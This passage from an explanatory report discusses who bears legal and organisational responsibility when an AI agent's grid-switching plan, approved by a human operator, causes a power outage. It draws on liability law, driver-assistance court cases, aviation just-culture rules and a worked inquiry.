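Energy regulators can also penalise companies after an outage. In August 2019, a blackout in Britain cut off more than a million customers. Two generating companies and a distribution company later agreed to pay a total of £10.5 million, mostly because generators had disconnected when they should have stayed connected. Such payments can go to a public fund, so they do not necessarily compensate the customers who lost power.

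Criminal law usually requires more serious fault, and prosecutors are most likely to act when someone dies. After two trains collided near Bad Aibling, Germany, in February 2016, killing 12 people, a court sentenced the dispatcher to three and a half years in prison for negligent homicide. He had been playing a game on his phone and gave the trains wrong signals. Like Vasquez in the Uber case, he had neglected the main task of his job. The power-line operator used the available time to assess the plan, so a similar conviction would be hard to justify even if the outage killed someone.

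A company can face charges too. In Britain, it commits corporate manslaughter if the way it organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management's role is a substantial part of that breach. If managers had ignored repeated warnings that operators could not assess the agent's plans in time, the company would be at much greater legal risk than if an operator had made one honest mistake. British companies can also commit a health and safety offence by exposing the public to risk, even if nobody gets hurt.

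### Can a company blame the AI?

California's law AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 is narrower than it may sound, because the claimant still has to prove every part of the case. Defendants can present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was at fault. In the power-line case, neither the grid company nor the developer could defend itself by saying that the agent had devised the plan on its own. The grid company could still argue that the developer had supplied an outdated limit, and both companies could argue that the operator should have rejected the plan.

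The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the human more strongly. It lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely without a person monitoring them. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", immune from prosecution for offences such as dangerous driving. The vehicle can signal this person to take over, and the immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. In 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

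The regulator can fine the company or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, but the company does not stand trial for dangerous driving in the user's place. It does commit a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information. Under a separate law from 2018, people injured by a self-driving vehicle can claim compensation from its insurer without first having to find out whether the software or a person made the mistake. The insurer can then pursue whoever was at fault.

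### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A US case shows how a court can divide liability when a person fails to supervise a machine. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing nearby. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

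On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total Tesla owed to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the victims separately. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused its request to overturn the verdict.

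The jury accepted that the driver, McGee, was mainly at fault but still held the manufacturer, Tesla, liable. Under Florida law, each party generally pays only its own share of the compensation. Under the EU's new directive, the victims could have claimed full compensation from the manufacturer of a defective car, because McGee was a third party. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the award against Tesla.

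### From the road to the control room

Driving cases show that a manufacturer can still be liable when a human supervisor makes a mistake. The British Act shows that lawmakers can decide in advance who is responsible at each moment, including during a handover. A similar law for grids could let an authorised agent switch lines within set limits and protect operators from prosecution for what it does. The power-line agent's operator would not qualify for this protection, because a person must approve each of the agent's actions. In that respect, the operator is more like a driver using driver assistance, who remains responsible for the journey.

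These cases offer much less guidance on what a court should expect of the operator. McGee only had to watch the road, a task that jurors understand from experience. Whether a switching plan will overload a second line is a question for experts, and the line's condition may not be visible to anyone in the control room.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much, but a grid company has less reason to claim that advertising misled it, because it employs engineers who can test the agent and negotiate its terms. A car crash usually injures a few people badly, while an outage can cause thousands of small financial losses that the law often does not compensate.

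### The power-line outage under these rules

Suppose the outage happens in an EU country in 2028, and the developer first released the agent in January 2027. The new Product Liability Directive would then apply. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act probably would not, because the private grid company put the agent into service before December 2027 and has not significantly changed the agent's design. Monthly retraining that the developer planned from the start might not count as a significant change.

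| What went wrong | Operator | Grid company | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator ignored a warning in the handover notes, and the agent had no defect | Negligent, but unlikely to pay personally | Vicariously liable, subject to any legal limits for grid companies | Probably not liable |
| The developer used an outdated limit for the second line | Probably not negligent | Liable if it was careless too, for example in testing the agent | Liable for the defect, and possibly in negligence |
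| Everyone took reasonable care, but a rare combination of loads defeated the agent | Not negligent | Not negligent | Liable if the agent was less safe than people can expect and the developer could have discovered the defect |

In the second version, the user of the home ventilator can claim full compensation from the developer, even if the operator could have caught the error. A factory that lost a day's production has to prove negligence, and its claim may still fail because the loss is purely economic.

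Philosophers such as Matthias would see a responsibility gap in the third version. The ventilator user can still be compensated under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay even if nobody is to blame. The factory has no claim under the directive and nobody to sue for negligence, so it bears the loss unless a contract or insurance policy covers the outage.

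## How can an organisation assign responsibility before anything goes wrong?

Before launch, a grid company can settle who will make each decision about the power-line agent and who will have to explain it, although it cannot change liability law. It can do this by listing the decisions that shape an outcome, naming a person for each one, and checking whether that person could realistically decide otherwise. This method combines working practice in power grids and aviation with several research proposals, and the combination is untested.

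### Naming a decision-maker in advance

An overload on a power grid may involve several control centres, field teams and neighbouring companies. Mussi and colleagues report that operating rules designate a lead operator in advance, for example by geographic area or by escalation to management. In air traffic management, airlines, airports and technical staff may all contribute to a decision, but one supervisor or controller usually has the final say.

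A rule that names a lead operator prevents two control centres from each waiting for the other to act. But it doesn't cover the people who chose the agent's goals or approved its release months earlier, so an inquiry that relied on this rule alone would examine only the people in the control room.

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has assigned responsibilities across a wider group of organisations. In May 2026, it released a guideline on the risks that very large electricity users, such as data centres, create for the grid. According to NYSRC's *Recent NERC Action Regarding Large Load* (2026), an appendix identifies which organisations lead, coordinate, monitor, or provide or specify requirements for these risks. This distinction is useful after a failure because the organisation monitoring a risk should explain any missed warning, and the lead organisation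 should explain any failure to act.

A grid company could borrow the guideline's format, although the guideline concerns electricity users rather than AI. In 2024, NERC also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. Neither document is binding. NERC's binding standards apply only to organisations on its register. Software developers are not on it, so a grid company has to write the developer's duties into a contract.

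### When the decision-maker depends on the situation

In Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, the right decision-maker depends on what the infrastructure is doing. They propose a "hybrid governance" of critical infrastructure with four modes:

- Full automation is for actions that people are too slow to take, such as balancing loads within milliseconds.
- In steady operation, the AI acts while a person watches and can take over.
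- Restoring service or reconfiguring a network requires a person's approval.
- In a crisis, people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI works within them. This is called "human-in-command".

The power-line case fits two of these modes. The switching action reconfigures the grid, which calls for approval, but it is also meant to stop a failure from spreading, which can call for full automation. A person can answer within eight minutes but may not have time for a thorough check. The company has to set its own boundary between the two modes, for instance by letting the agent act alone when less than three minutes remain. Whoever sets this boundary should be able to explain it.

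Sharma and Pursiainen make a conceptual argument and report no trial. They expect systems to switch between modes or run several at once, so a company that adopted their scheme would also have to log each switch.

### Nine decisions and four checks

Nine decisions shape what the power-line agent does and what happens after a mistake: its goals, its limits, its training, its release, its updates, the acceptance of each action, monitoring, stopping the agent, and the inquiry. For each decision, the company names a person, not a department, and checks whether that person has four things:

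- Information: the facts that might count against the decision.
- Time: long enough to use those facts.
- Means: another workable option, and the tools to find it.
- Authority: the power to choose that option without someone else's permission.

If an operator lacks the information or time needed to make a decision, the company should supply it. Otherwise, whoever withheld it has to answer for the gap. This is fair because that person could have decided otherwise, while the operator could not. The rule also gives managers a reason to fix gaps before launch.

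A person can be answerable for a gap without deserving blame for it. In an example from Chopra and Singh, a regulator calls a lender to account because its algorithm rejects worthy black applicants for mortgages. The regulator finds that the lender broke no rule, could not have known, and was not negligent. Accountability also requires someone entitled to ask for an explanation, so the company should record whom each person answers to. The operator might answer to the control-room manager, and the director of operations to the energy regulator.

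For the power-line agent, the table might look like this before launch.

| Decision | Who decides | What is missing | Who answers if the gap remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals: what the agent optimises | Director of operations | Nothing | Director of operations |
| Limits: how much each line may carry | Head of grid planning | Nothing | Head of grid planning |
| Training: data and simulator | Developer's training lead | Nothing, because the developer can read the grid company's records | Developer's training lead |
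| Release: whether the agent goes live | Release manager at the grid company | Information: the developer supplies only average results | Developer's head of product |
| Updates: whether a new version goes live | Release manager | Authority: new versions install automatically | Director of operations, who agreed to this |
| Acceptance of each action | Operator on duty | Information and means: no predicted loads and no second plan | Director of operations, who set the launch date |
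| Monitoring: finding patterns in many decisions | Performance analyst | Time: one day a month | The analyst's manager |
| Stopping: switching the agent off | Shift supervisor | Authority: needs the director's permission | Director of operations |
| Inquiry: finding out what happened | Head of safety | Means: no access to the developer's logs | Manager who negotiated the contract |

Some gaps are much easier to fix than others. The director can sign a memo that lets the shift supervisor stop the agent, but adding a display of predicted loads might delay the launch by months. If the director launches without the display, the table records that choice while everyone still remembers the reasons.

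The release decision needs evidence from the grid where the agent will run. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker aircraft was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The MAX version differed in key ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about. If a developer similarly offers results from another country's grid, the release manager should ask what differs.

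People who monitor a system need to understand it. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI affects operations. An analyst who sees only a monthly success rate may lack the information to find a problem, even with plenty of time.

The company should also name one senior manager to speak to customers about the whole outage, so that the people in the table don't refer customers to one another. That manager can use the others' explanations but cannot make customers collect them.

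### Does the rule let careless operators escape?

The test for whether an operator had enough time and information is what the job made available, not what the operator happened to know. Otherwise, the rule would seem to reward any operator who claims after an outage to have lacked either. If a warning was in the handover notes and the operator had time to read them, the operator counts as having had the information. An operator who misses an alarm while playing a game on a phone is still answerable, because he missed it through his own inattention.

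The company can also use a simulator to test in advance whether operators have time for a particular check. Suppose 17 of 20 trained operators complete it within 8 minutes. An operator who later skips the check will find it hard to argue that there was no time. But a group of 20 gives only a rough estimate, so the exercise cannot show that nearly everyone could complete the check in that time.

A harder case is an operator who clicks "accept" after five seconds without reading the plan, when the screen lacked the information that would have revealed the fault. A careful colleague would have accepted the same plan, so under the rule this operator does not answer for failing to prevent the outage. Accepting the plan unread was still careless, and the company can deal with that as it would if there had been no outage. If it punishes such carelessness only when an outage follows, the punishment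 depends on luck.

Managers can also abuse the rule. A company might put information in a 400-page manual and count it as supplied, or give operators the authority to reject a plan and then criticise anyone who does. The same simulator exercises offer some protection, because they show whether operators can find the information and act on it. The company could also check whether operators who reject plans get worse appraisals than those who accept them.

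An organisation learns of some gaps only if operators report them. An operator who notices that the screen hides neighbouring lines should report it, and a manager who receives the report and does nothing is then accountable for the gap. Operators are unlikely to report a gap if they expect to be punished for the mistake that revealed it.

### Honest mistakes and gross negligence

Aviation has dealt with this problem through "just culture". *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Baumgartner and Malakis, 2023) quotes the EU's legal definition, under which front-line staff are not punished for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

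The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, prohibits organisations from using information from safety reports to attribute blame or liability. Employers may not penalise people for what a report reveals about them, whether they wrote it or are mentioned in it. Each organisation must adopt internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives, and employees can complain to a national body if the organisation breaks those rules.

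The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover someone who shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and profoundly fails to take the care the situation plainly required, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

This exception is much narrower than ordinary carelessness. A civil court might find an operator negligent for overlooking one line in the handover notes during a busy shift, but that operator has probably not shown severe disregard of an obvious risk. Under aviation-style rules, the grid company would not discipline the operator over what a safety report revealed, though it would still want an explanation and might change the layout of the notes. Discipline would be much easier to justify for an operator who dismissed a flashing overload warning to finish a game.

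People disagree about cases in between. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (Langejan, 2023), a student thesis at Lund University, concluded that it is unrealistic to expect a common European understanding of the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. A company can at least decide who will draw that boundary. Under a just-culture declaration hosted by the EU's railway agency (ERA, 2022), internal rules should define how unacceptable behaviour is determined and who is involved. A grid company might appoint a panel with an experienced operator from another control room, a safety specialist and a staff representative. The director who launched the agent should not sit on the panel.

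AI raises a further question about what counts as an honest mistake. Baumgartner and Malakis, both air traffic controllers, imagine a colleague who receives a peculiar suggestion from an AI assistant. Controllers do not usually receive formal training in machine learning, so if a decision goes wrong because they lack it, the decision is arguably commensurate with their training and it is hard to blame them. Baumgartner and Malakis argue that the "black box" seems to be an organisational responsibility. This matches the rule for missing information, because the organisation decides how much training to provide.

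Their article is an opinion piece that raises questions without claiming to settle them. HindSight's *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle* (2023), from the same issue of the aviation safety magazine, warns against placing an undue burden on human operators and suggests a sliding scale of liability. *The future of Air Traffic Management*, from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, calls for reflection on how new technology affects just culture. EUROCONTROL's *Human Factors Newsletter* (2025) describes a conference on "Justice and Automation" for judges and aviation staff.

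A grid company can voluntarily adopt just-culture rules and promise not to discipline operators for honest mistakes. These rules bind only the company, so it cannot guarantee that prosecutors or courts will never see what operators reported. Even in aviation, the protection from legal proceedings is subject to national criminal law.

### What the decision record should contain

Investigators need to know what the operator could see at the time, which is often hard to reconstruct later. In this version of the power-line case, the agent's software still uses the second line's old limit of 1,000 amps, although the grid company has reduced it to 900. The system automatically records most of the following.

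| Item | Record of the outage |
|---|---|
| Agent version | Version 14, in use since 2 a.m. that day |
| Inputs | First line at 108% of its limit, second line carrying 700 amps with a stated limit of 1,000 |
| Options shown | One switching plan, with no predicted loads on other lines |
| Stated confidence | 96% |
| Time available | 8 minutes |
| Operator's action | Accepted after 6 minutes and 10 seconds |
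| Operator's reason | "First line needs relief, no warnings on the lines nearby" |

The record should include an image of the screen, because the software's data can include a value that the operator cannot see. The operator's available time should be counted from when the recommendation appears. If the agent had taken 3 of the 12 minutes to produce its plan, the operator would have had only 5 minutes to decide before the 4-minute switching had to start.

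Reasons are the hardest part to collect. An operator with 8 minutes has no time to write a detailed explanation, but could choose from a short list, such as "checked and agree", "no better option" or "could not check in time", and add a voice note after the emergency. Records of "could not check in time" also help the company to maintain its table. If operators select this option for a third of acceptances during storms, they lack the time to check in storms, even if their job description assumes they have it.

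Operators will give defensive reasons if managers use those reasons in appraisals. The company could store the reasons separately and let only the safety team read them. The European Union suggests a similar separation in aviation between the departments that handle safety reports and the rest of the organisation. The company may need to keep the records for longer than the six months that the AI Act will require for logs, because customers can have three years to bring a product liability claim.

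### The outage inquiry, step by step

Suppose that before launch the company lets the shift supervisor stop the agent and obtains access to the developer's logs, but leaves the other gaps open. After the outage, the head of safety starts with what the operator could have seen and works back to the release, the training and the goals. Investigators know that the second line overloaded, but the operator did not know this when making the decision, so they should reconstruct what the operator could see before they judge it.

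The control-room screen showed the second line at 700 amps, 78% of its correct limit of 900, with no warning. The agent had calculated that the switching would raise the load to 940 amps. That was 94% of the limit in the agent's software and 104% of the correct limit, but the operator saw neither percentage.

The operator had the authority to reject the plan but had no alternative to use. A full simulation would have revealed the overload, but it takes 10 minutes. The investigators then showed the original screen to 20 trained operators, and 19 accepted the plan. When the screen showed the predicted load of 940 amps beside the 900-amp limit, only 4 accepted it. The operator still has to explain the decision, but nothing so far suggests carelessness.

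The missing display therefore contributed to the outage, and the director has to explain why the company launched without it. But a display that used the agent's own limit would have shown a reassuring 94%, so the investigators should not conclude that just any display would have prevented the outage.

The next responsibility is monitoring. Twice in the previous two months, the agent had sent more than 900 amps along the second line for a few minutes, and the load had fallen again before the line disconnected. The analyst had one day a month for monitoring and had not compared the agent's plans with the control room's limits. The manager who set those hours has to explain that decision. The shift supervisor had the authority to stop the agent but had heard nothing about these incidents.

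The investigators then check whether the update that went live at 2 a.m. caused the outage. When they replay the case with version 13, it recommends the same action because it contains the same outdated limit. The automatic release is still a weakness, but it did not cause this outage. Detailed test results would not have helped the release manager either. The developer's tests also used the old limit, so every version passed.

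The error arose in training. The head of grid planning reduced the limit in March and recorded the change where the developer could read it, but the developer's training lead kept using a copy from January. The training lead had the information, time, means and authority to check, so remains answerable for the error and may also deserve blame. If the head of grid planning had not recorded the change, the head of grid planning would have been answerable instead.

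Finally, the investigators look at the goals. The director had agreed to a reward that penalised loads only above a line's limit, because a safety margin would have cost money. Even with the outdated limit of 1,000 amps, a 10% margin would have ruled out the plan, since 940 amps is more than 900. The director may have had good reasons to accept the risk, but has to explain them.

The inquiry finds several explanations rather than a single root cause. Kroll and colleagues consider this normal, because accidents in complex systems arise from a combination of factors. An investigator who stopped at the first fault would have blamed the display and left the wrong limit in the software.

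Safety findings and discipline should remain separate. ICAO's *Just Culture* (2026), workshop material from the UN's aviation agency, quotes the international rule that the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. If the training lead's conduct seems serious enough for discipline, the developer should take it up in a separate process.

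The inquiry also needs a deadline. When an aviation organisation identifies a safety risk from reported incidents, the European Union requires it to send the authorities any preliminary results within 30 days of being notified, and normally the final ones within three months. The organisation must also regularly tell staff what it has changed. A grid company that followed this example would tell its operators about the outdated limit long before a court decided who should pay.

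### Auditors and mediators

The head of safety works for the same company as the director, so an outsider should check the table too. Boltz and colleagues include a neutral auditor, such as a body authorised by the state, in their architecture for self-adaptive sociotechnical systems.

The architecture also places two pieces of software between people and the system. A "connector" represents one person's values and preferences, and that person has full control over it. A "mediator" checks the system's behaviour against the law and negotiates compromises between the system and the connectors. In an emergency department, for example, a patient could use a connector to give up a place in the queue to an elderly patient, and a clinician could use one to set conditions on overtime. The mediator would check that the new queue order was still lawful.

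On a power grid, a hospital's connector might report that the backup generator is under repair, and the mediator could then block any plan that puts the hospital's line at risk. This would give the agent information that the operator may not have. The company would also have to add to its table who owns the mediator, who updates it when the law changes and who decides what happens if negotiation takes longer than 8 minutes.

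Boltz and colleagues list ownership, operation and communication delays among their open problems. They also want a fallback policy, which may limit the system's involvement or block it altogether. Blocking the power-line agent would let the first line disconnect, so a grid company would need a safer fallback. Their vision paper illustrates its ideas with the triage example but does not test them.

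Kroll and colleagues say that model-focused audits and documentation are "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" when nobody considers how they lead to safer outcomes. An auditor could tick off all nine rows of the table without discovering that the release manager sees only averages.

A better audit would test whether the arrangements work. The auditor could put an outdated line limit into a test copy of the agent and see whether anyone catches it before release, or ask the shift supervisor to stop the agent during an exercise and time how long it takes. Kroll and colleagues also recommend senior safety roles, critical reviews after near misses, and incentives for staff who habitually look for faults.

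CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes the AI4REALNET project's work up to September 2025. The researchers upgraded existing simulators of power grids, railways and air traffic, and defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios. Software simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well the AI copes, and the project also has protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. A grid company could use similar simulations to find out whether its operators have enough time and information.

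The support for lead-operator rules and just culture comes from daily use in control rooms and airlines, which shows that organisations can work with them. But aviation developed its rules for reporting incidents, not for judging people who follow a learned agent's advice. A company could learn more by introducing the answerability table in some control rooms before others and comparing how many gaps each group reports and fixes before launch.
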